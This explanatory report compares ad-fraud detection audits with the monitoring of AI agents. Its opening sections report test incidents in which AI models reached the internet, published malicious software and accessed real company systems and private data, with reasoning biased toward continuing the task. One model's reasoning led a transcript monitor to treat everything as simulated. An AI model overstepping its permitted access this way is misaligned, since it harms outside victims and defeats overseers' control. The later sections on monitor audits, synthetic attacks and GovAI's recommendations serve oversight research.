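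By the time Anthropic found the incidents, some of the damage was permanent. PyPI had removed the malicious software within an hour, but fifteen systems had already run it. The companies could change stolen passwords and perhaps restore a deleted account from a backup. Money might compensate the victims whose private data had been read, but it would not restore their privacy.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the software at about its 1,400th. An alarm triggered by the unexpected connection could have stopped it well before any outsider was affected. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly connects to the internet.

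Reviewing the transcript afterwards might not have revealed the problem. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads completed transcripts, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they take effect, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

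### What made the models stop

In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly believed their targets were part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had changed its mind. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the session one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task.

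Clear information worked better than hints. In replays where a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do so. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it was active on the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A firmer note from the operator stopped this activity completely.

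The research model also needed permission to stop. Anthropic replayed the test from the point where the model's target disappeared, and told the model it could end a broken test without a penalty. It stopped in every replay.

But written limits can lose their effect during a long session. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of its limits came right before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This is another reason to enforce important limits in the system itself, for example by blocking the internet connection.

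Training can also help. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. The company instead released a version trained without these tasks, because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a model given more of these tasks halfway through training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released version averaged 4.1.

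Liability might have influenced that choice. A company that expects to pay for its model's break-ins has more reason to accept a slightly less convenient model. But it can respond only to risks it knows about, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown how serious this risk was.

### Which actions can wait for review

A company can't apply the same checks to everything an agent does. The right time to check an action depends mainly on whether the company could repair any damage it causes.

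| The agent's action | How the company could undo it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a document that keeps old versions | Restore an old version | Afterwards |
| Refund $30 to a customer | Recover the money or accept the loss | Afterwards, with a daily limit |
| Send a routine email | Cancel it before it leaves | During a short delay |
| Pay a new supplier | Cancel the payment before it leaves | During a longer delay |
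| Send customer data to an outsider | Not possible | Before the action |
| Erase a database and its backups | Not possible | Before the action |

The daily limit on refunds matters because small losses add up. An agent that wrongly refunds $30 to each of 5,000 customers costs the shop $150,000, even though a single refund is hardly worth a reviewer's time.

A delay is useful only if someone or something checks the action before the delay ends. Holding emails for ten minutes achieves nothing if the monitor runs once a night. Delaying payments to new suppliers by a day might give an accountant time to compare the bill with the order, much as a 30-day delay gives an ad network time to find fraud.

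Companies can also make more actions reversible. If deleted files go into a bin for 30 days and the agent can't empty it, reviewers can check most deletions later. Nothing similar works for secrets, because once an outsider has read a file, the company can't be sure that every copy is gone.

### The cost of asking first

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, that takes about 83 hours, or a full working day for ten people. If only 1% of the actions need approval and each takes two minutes, one person can do it in three hours and 20 minutes. The agents also have to wait for approval, so a job that starts in the evening may stall until morning.

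If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *v* the chance that a reviewer refuses a harmful one, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of a review, then approval is worth its cost when

*bvL* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $2, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewer refuses half of the harmful ones. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a harmful action would cost more than $40,000. Small refunds fall below that threshold, but erasing a customer database might exceed it.

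Review is worth much less if reviewers approve by habit. At the 13.6% refusal rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, a harmful action would have to cost about $147,000 for the same review to be worth $2. Asking for approval less often should help, but most of those testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

Reviewers may also catch more dangerous actions if approval requests state the consequences. A reviewer asked "Run this command?" has to work out what the command does, but the danger is hard to miss in "Permanently delete 40,000 customer records, with no backup?" If an agent never needs to erase backups, the company should give it an account that can't erase them rather than rely on a reviewer.

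## Who checks the detectors

An ad network loses money when it discards a click. If the personal finance blogger clicks on the accounting firm's ad at $6 a click, Google gives up its $2 share by calling the click invalid. On its own search page, where no publisher takes a share, it gives up the whole $6. The firm can't see the filters, so it can't easily tell whether Google makes them strict enough.

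Providers of AI agents have a similar conflict of interest. Blocking a session may annoy a paying customer, and publishing how often agents misbehave may embarrass the company that made the model.

### Google's stake in its own filters

Many filters compare a number with a threshold. For example, a filter might reject all clicks from a computer that clicks on the same ad more than ten times a week. Raising the limit to 20 would bring in more revenue. Tuzhilin investigated at length who chose these thresholds at Google. He concluded that, with two exceptions, engineers chose them without input from the finance department or the business units.

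In one case, Google disabled an internet address because of suspicious clicking. A business unit asked for a second investigation because an important customer was using the address. Google would restore it only if the investigation found nothing wrong, which Tuzhilin thought was reasonable.

The other exception was the double click. Google had ignored third and later clicks since it introduced payment per click in February 2002, but it charged for the second. By the time it considered dropping that charge in early 2005, it was publicly traded, and the change would noticeably reduce its total revenue. Managers therefore discussed the financial effects before Google stopped charging in March 2005. Tuzhilin approved of the decision but could not see why it had taken so long.

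This doesn't prove that Google delayed the change to protect its revenue. Nobody Tuzhilin interviewed had worked on click fraud in 2002, so he couldn't find out why the company had originally charged for second clicks. But an auditor who looked only at thresholds would have missed the decision that involved the most money, which was what to count as a click.

Tuzhilin's inspection also had limits. He visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen of its employees and relied on documents the company gave him. He disclosed that he had once consulted for Click Forensics on a click fraud project. His access let him judge secret filters without publishing their thresholds, but he inspected them only once, and Google kept changing them.

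### What the Media Rating Council requires

Accreditation by the Media Rating Council involves repeated audits. The council's 2020 standard covers what a measurement company should detect and how it must run its detection.

The company has to describe every detection procedure in writing, in enough detail for a colleague to take it over. It also needs evidence for each rule. For example, if it rejects computers that click more than ten times a week, it should have data showing that such clicks are rarely genuine. It must keep the evidence for at least a year after it changes or drops a rule. Someone must test and approve each change before it takes effect.

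At least once a year, the company must assess its risks and check whether its old rules still work. It must do this separately for websites, phone apps and streaming TV, unless it can show that the risks are similar. It must also analyse false positives and missed invalid traffic, but it can keep the results internal.

An office independent of the sales department must protect the quality of the figures, and its head must be senior enough to influence company policy. At Google, such an office could have argued against charging for double clicks, but management would still have made the decision.

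Under the Council's rules, the decision rate, the share of traffic a company can judge, includes traffic for which the company has partial but sufficient information. In the standard's example, a company has full information on 80 of 100 ads, partial but sufficient information on five, too little on another five and none on the last ten, so its decision rate is 85%. Only customers the company has vetted should see the rate, because a low one could help fraudsters find where they are less likely to be caught.

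A publisher who thinks the company has wrongly removed his traffic should first try to settle the dispute informally. If that fails, he can make a formal request with detailed records, and the standard suggests 30 days to resolve it. The Council may then review the data and propose a solution, but this step is voluntary and not binding. The formal procedure also covers only disagreements between accredited measurements, so a blogger with only his own visitor log may be unable to use it.

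Companies must also correct old figures. When a company finishes a filter for a newly discovered kind of fraud, it must apply the filter to at least the previous 14 days, if it still has the data. If a botnet has been running for 60 days, the company might correct only the last 14, unless the length of a campaign or a contract calls for a longer search. If the error is large enough, the company must tell both buyers and sellers.

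### How large an error has to be

Many of these duties apply only to "material" errors, which usually means at least 5% of all reported activity. A detector can miss much more than 5% of the fraud and still stay below that threshold. Suppose 400 of 10,000 ads went to bots and the detector caught 100 of them. Its recall is only 25%, but the 300 ads it missed are 3% of all activity, so the error isn't material.

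The Council also expects companies to look for and correct smaller errors, and auditors can lower the threshold for very large campaigns. The 5% limit makes some sense for advertising, where a small error costs a small share of the budget. It would be useless for AI agents, because if 1 session in 100,000 is bad, a monitor that catches nothing is wrong about only 0.001% of sessions. An auditor of agent monitors would have to consider what share of the bad sessions the monitor missed and how much harm those sessions did.

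### Changes since 2020

Browsers and privacy laws have made it harder for detectors to get some of the information they use, especially IP addresses. The 2024 update by Ivie and colleagues requires companies to study every year how much their methods depend on such information, and to break down their decision rate by source and reason. An advertiser can then see whether a site's traffic is hard to judge because its readers use private browsers or for another reason.

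Companies that look for sophisticated fraud must also do more about false site and app names. If they receive reliable information about the site or app named in an offer, they should compare it with where the ad actually appeared. The update explicitly includes TV app identifiers, which BADBOX 3.0 later faked on a large scale. These companies must also report the share of invalid activity for each site or app with enough traffic, so that advertisers can avoid the worst ones.

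In 2025, the Council published separate requirements for filtering traffic before an advertiser buys an ad. As of December 2026, it had not yet published its standards for AI.

### A certificate against fraud

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an advertising industry body, awards companies a "Certified Against Fraud" seal. Its guidelines, as quoted in DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*, require a company to filter every paid transaction, either before or after the purchase. A certified company may therefore deliver ads to bots, as long as it removes those ads from the count afterwards.

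TAG promotes studies reporting much less invalid traffic among certified companies than elsewhere, but it commissioned those studies itself. Even an independent comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies with little fraud may be the most willing to apply for a certificate, and any such study counts only the fraud its detectors recognise.

### Ads delivered to known bots

In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* cast doubt on the value of such checks. Adalytics, which analyses campaigns for advertisers, obtained records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes such as research and security. One belonged to the HTTP Archive and identifies itself as a bot, another belonged to URLScan.io, and the third belonged to a company that Adalytics did not name. The records covered more than two million websites over more than seven years.

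Every visitor in these records was a bot, so every ad in them had gone to a bot. Adalytics found ads from thousands of organisations, including the US Navy. Some advertisers told Adalytics they were paying millions of dollars a year for services meant to keep their ads away from bots.

Adalytics also examined the verdicts of Integral Ad Science, a competitor of DoubleVerify. One of Integral's tools classed 17% of visits by declared bots (those that announce themselves) as valid human traffic, and 77% of visits by undeclared bots, so its recall on these samples was 83% and 23% respectively.

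Sometimes the tool recognised the bot and an ad appeared anyway. In February 2023, the tool correctly flagged a visit by URLScan.io's bot to a quilting blog, but the bot still received an ad for the Grand Ole Opry. Several companies handle each ad, and one of them can fail to act on another's warning.

Some publishers were themselves blocking bots that openly identify themselves, which are the easiest kind to detect. Adalytics set an ordinary browser to identify itself as the HTTP Archive's bot and visited several news sites. Reuters blocked it and showed no ads, while the *Washington Post* showed it an ad for Google's Gemini.

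Adalytics didn't claim to know how common such ads were or which company was at fault. The bots' records also don't show who paid. Adalytics said invoices and data from some advertisers suggested they had been charged, but it didn't publish these documents.

### Filtering before purchase and removal before billing

DoubleVerify replied that its critics had confused two services. One is meant to stop advertisers from buying ads that bots would see. The other checks ads after delivery and subtracts invalid ones from the number the advertiser should pay for.

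Suppose the accounting firm orders 1,000 ad views, and ten of them would go to bots. If a filter blocks the bots before the purchase, all 1,000 views go to people. If the check comes afterwards, the firm gets 990 views by people and should pay for only those. It may be no worse off financially, but the filter it paid for didn't keep the bots away.

Both companies could therefore be right about their main points, since the ads could have reached bots without costing the advertisers anything. What the advertisers paid depends on whether the company that bills them uses DoubleVerify's count. DoubleVerify's list of questions for advertisers mentions "delayed or manual 'clawback' processes", which suggests that refunds aren't always automatic.

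DoubleVerify reviewed the 115 examples in the report. It found no sign that it had been measuring the ad in 62 of them, and its records for another ten were too old to check. It found that it had correctly identified the bot after delivery in all the remaining 43. If those were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that its recall was at least 93%. But Adalytics chose the examples, and DoubleVerify was assessing its own performance.

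DoubleVerify also pointed out that more than 90% of the examples came from URLScan.io's bot, which by default presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. This is a fair criticism of a report that placed so much weight on declared bots, but it doesn't explain why the HTTP Archive's declared bot also received ads. DoubleVerify said that some buying platforms don't support that kind of filtering, and some customers switch it off.

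DoubleVerify says that technical limits let bots or other general invalid traffic through its filter in fewer than 0.3% of ad views, and that it removes these views afterwards. In a campaign of a million views, that is fewer than 3,000, worth less than $15 at $5 per thousand. If the figure is right, most advertisers would lose little directly even if they had to pay for these views, but the figure comes from DoubleVerify's own data.

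### The interests on both sides

Adalytics works for advertisers and benefits if they doubt the companies that check their ads. DoubleVerify, one of those companies, accuses it of publishing reports to promote its own services. DoubleVerify has at least as much to lose. Rijo (2026), in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*, reports that DoubleVerify earned $117.6 million of its $205.6 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from evaluating ads before purchase, the kind of service that Adalytics had criticised. DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand ads, so it doesn't have Google's obvious reason to count a bad ad as good, but it has a reason to persuade customers that fraud is common and that its filters stop it.

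The dispute went to court in May 2025, when DoubleVerify sued Adalytics. Investors sued DoubleVerify and two of its officers the same month, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Adalytics asked the judge to dismiss the case against it, arguing that DoubleVerify did not dispute that its customers' ads had reached bots.

In the spring of 2026, the judge allowed DoubleVerify's claims of defamation and false advertising to proceed (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*), but did not find that the report was wrong. Tushnet (2026), in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, explains that DoubleVerify hadn't alleged that most of the disputed statements were literally false. DoubleVerify said in its own complaint that its filters stop 99% of unwanted general invalid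 traffic before purchase, so some gets through. True statements can still be defamatory if they imply something false, but this is harder to prove.

In August 2026, Nielsen's parent company agreed to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion. Shareholders approved the sale on October 29. Rijo reports that DoubleVerify will stop publishing its accounts once the sale closes, so outsiders will know less about how it makes money.

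### What accreditation did and did not certify

DoubleVerify had the Council's accreditation for detecting invalid traffic both before purchase and after delivery, and it had held TAG's certificate every year since the programme began. Both facts are consistent with the discovery that ads had reached bots.

The Council's auditors check whether a company follows the standard and can support its methods with evidence. Before accrediting a method for sophisticated invalid traffic, they must also establish that it is effective overall. But the standard requires only detection after delivery. Filtering before purchase is optional, partly because less information is available then.

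Accrediting a detector also doesn't guarantee that an ad exchange will act on its results or that an advertiser has switched the filter on. The Council doesn't let companies label the traffic that remains after filtering as "human", because some bots will get through and some invalid traffic comes from people.

An advertiser could easily miss these limits. According to Adalytics, several ad platforms had announced that HUMAN checked all their traffic before sale, and those platforms served ads to bots too.

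The same misunderstanding could arise with AI agents. An auditor might correctly certify that a monitor recognises 95% of excessive refunds, but a shop would still lose money if its payment system sent the refunds before anyone read the alarms.

### What AI companies publish about their own monitors

AI companies increasingly use agents for their own work, including safety research and training new models. They worry that a model with harmful goals could sabotage that work. A monitor therefore reads the agents' transcripts afterward and flags suspicious ones, which people review before deciding what to do.

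*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI policy research institute GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't tell from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published how well this monitoring works. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about it.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, a kind of planted test. They write transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, then check whether the monitor flags them. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how many reach a person, and later filters may discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it.

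In an invented example, a company monitors 80% of its agents' work. The monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, later filters keep two thirds of those, and reviewers recognise three quarters of the attacks they see. If real attacks are like the synthetic ones and are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored work, the share that the company catches is

0.8 × 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.36, or 36%.

A company that published only the 90% would give a very misleading impression, even though the number was correct.

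OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Google's evidence from overlapping filters had the same weakness. The evidence is also weaker if employees flagged few transcripts. If they had flagged 20 and the monitor caught all 20, its recall could still be as low as 86%, even for the kinds of misbehaviour employees notice.

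### GovAI's recommendations and the Council's rules

GovAI makes five recommendations, and most of them have at least a partial counterpart in the Council's standard.

| GovAI's recommendation | Closest rule for ad measurement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, by type of deployment | Report the decision rate, by type of device and media | Very similar |
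| Report the share of synthetic attacks sent to human review | Analyse missed invalid traffic internally | The Council doesn't require companies to publish recall |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Train reviewers and assess their performance | The Council doesn't require a public figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Correct figures within set periods | The Council sets deadlines but doesn't require companies to report the delay |
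| Make synthetic attacks resemble hypothetical real ones | Use relevant data to train and test classifiers | The Council has no detailed rules for planted attacks |

The first recommendation would be the easiest to adopt, because ad companies already report something similar. The last would be the hardest, because AI companies have few real cases of sabotage to imitate, whereas someone testing an ad detector can copy the behaviour of botnets that investigators have taken apart. People testing an AI monitor may have to guess what an attack would look like, and if they also built the monitor, it may be good at catching exactly the attacks they thought of.

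The delay matters more for agents than for clicks. If an agent has tampered with the training of a new model, two weeks may be long enough for other teams to build on the result.

Some of the Council's rules have no counterpart among the five recommendations, which don't include an outside auditor, written evidence for each detection rule, or a quality office independent of the people who want to release the model. They also leave out false positives and appeals. These matter less when a company monitors its own agents than when a false alarm could get a customer's account closed, but too many false alarms will still exhaust the reviewers.

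An AI company could publish the totals that GovAI asks for without revealing much about its methods, as ad companies do with campaign totals. It could show the attacks to an auditor in confidence. Ideally, the auditor would also write new attacks and report the results itself.

### Standards and laws for agent monitors

An auditor would need an accepted way to measure a monitor's performance, and work on one was still at an early stage in 2026. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (January 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives preliminary results from a prototype. The prototype measures how well monitors catch agents that secretly do a second task alongside the one they were given.

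California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect the same month, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. But the Act doesn't set how many attacks a monitor must catch, and a developer could describe its monitoring in general terms without publishing the figures that GovAI recommends.
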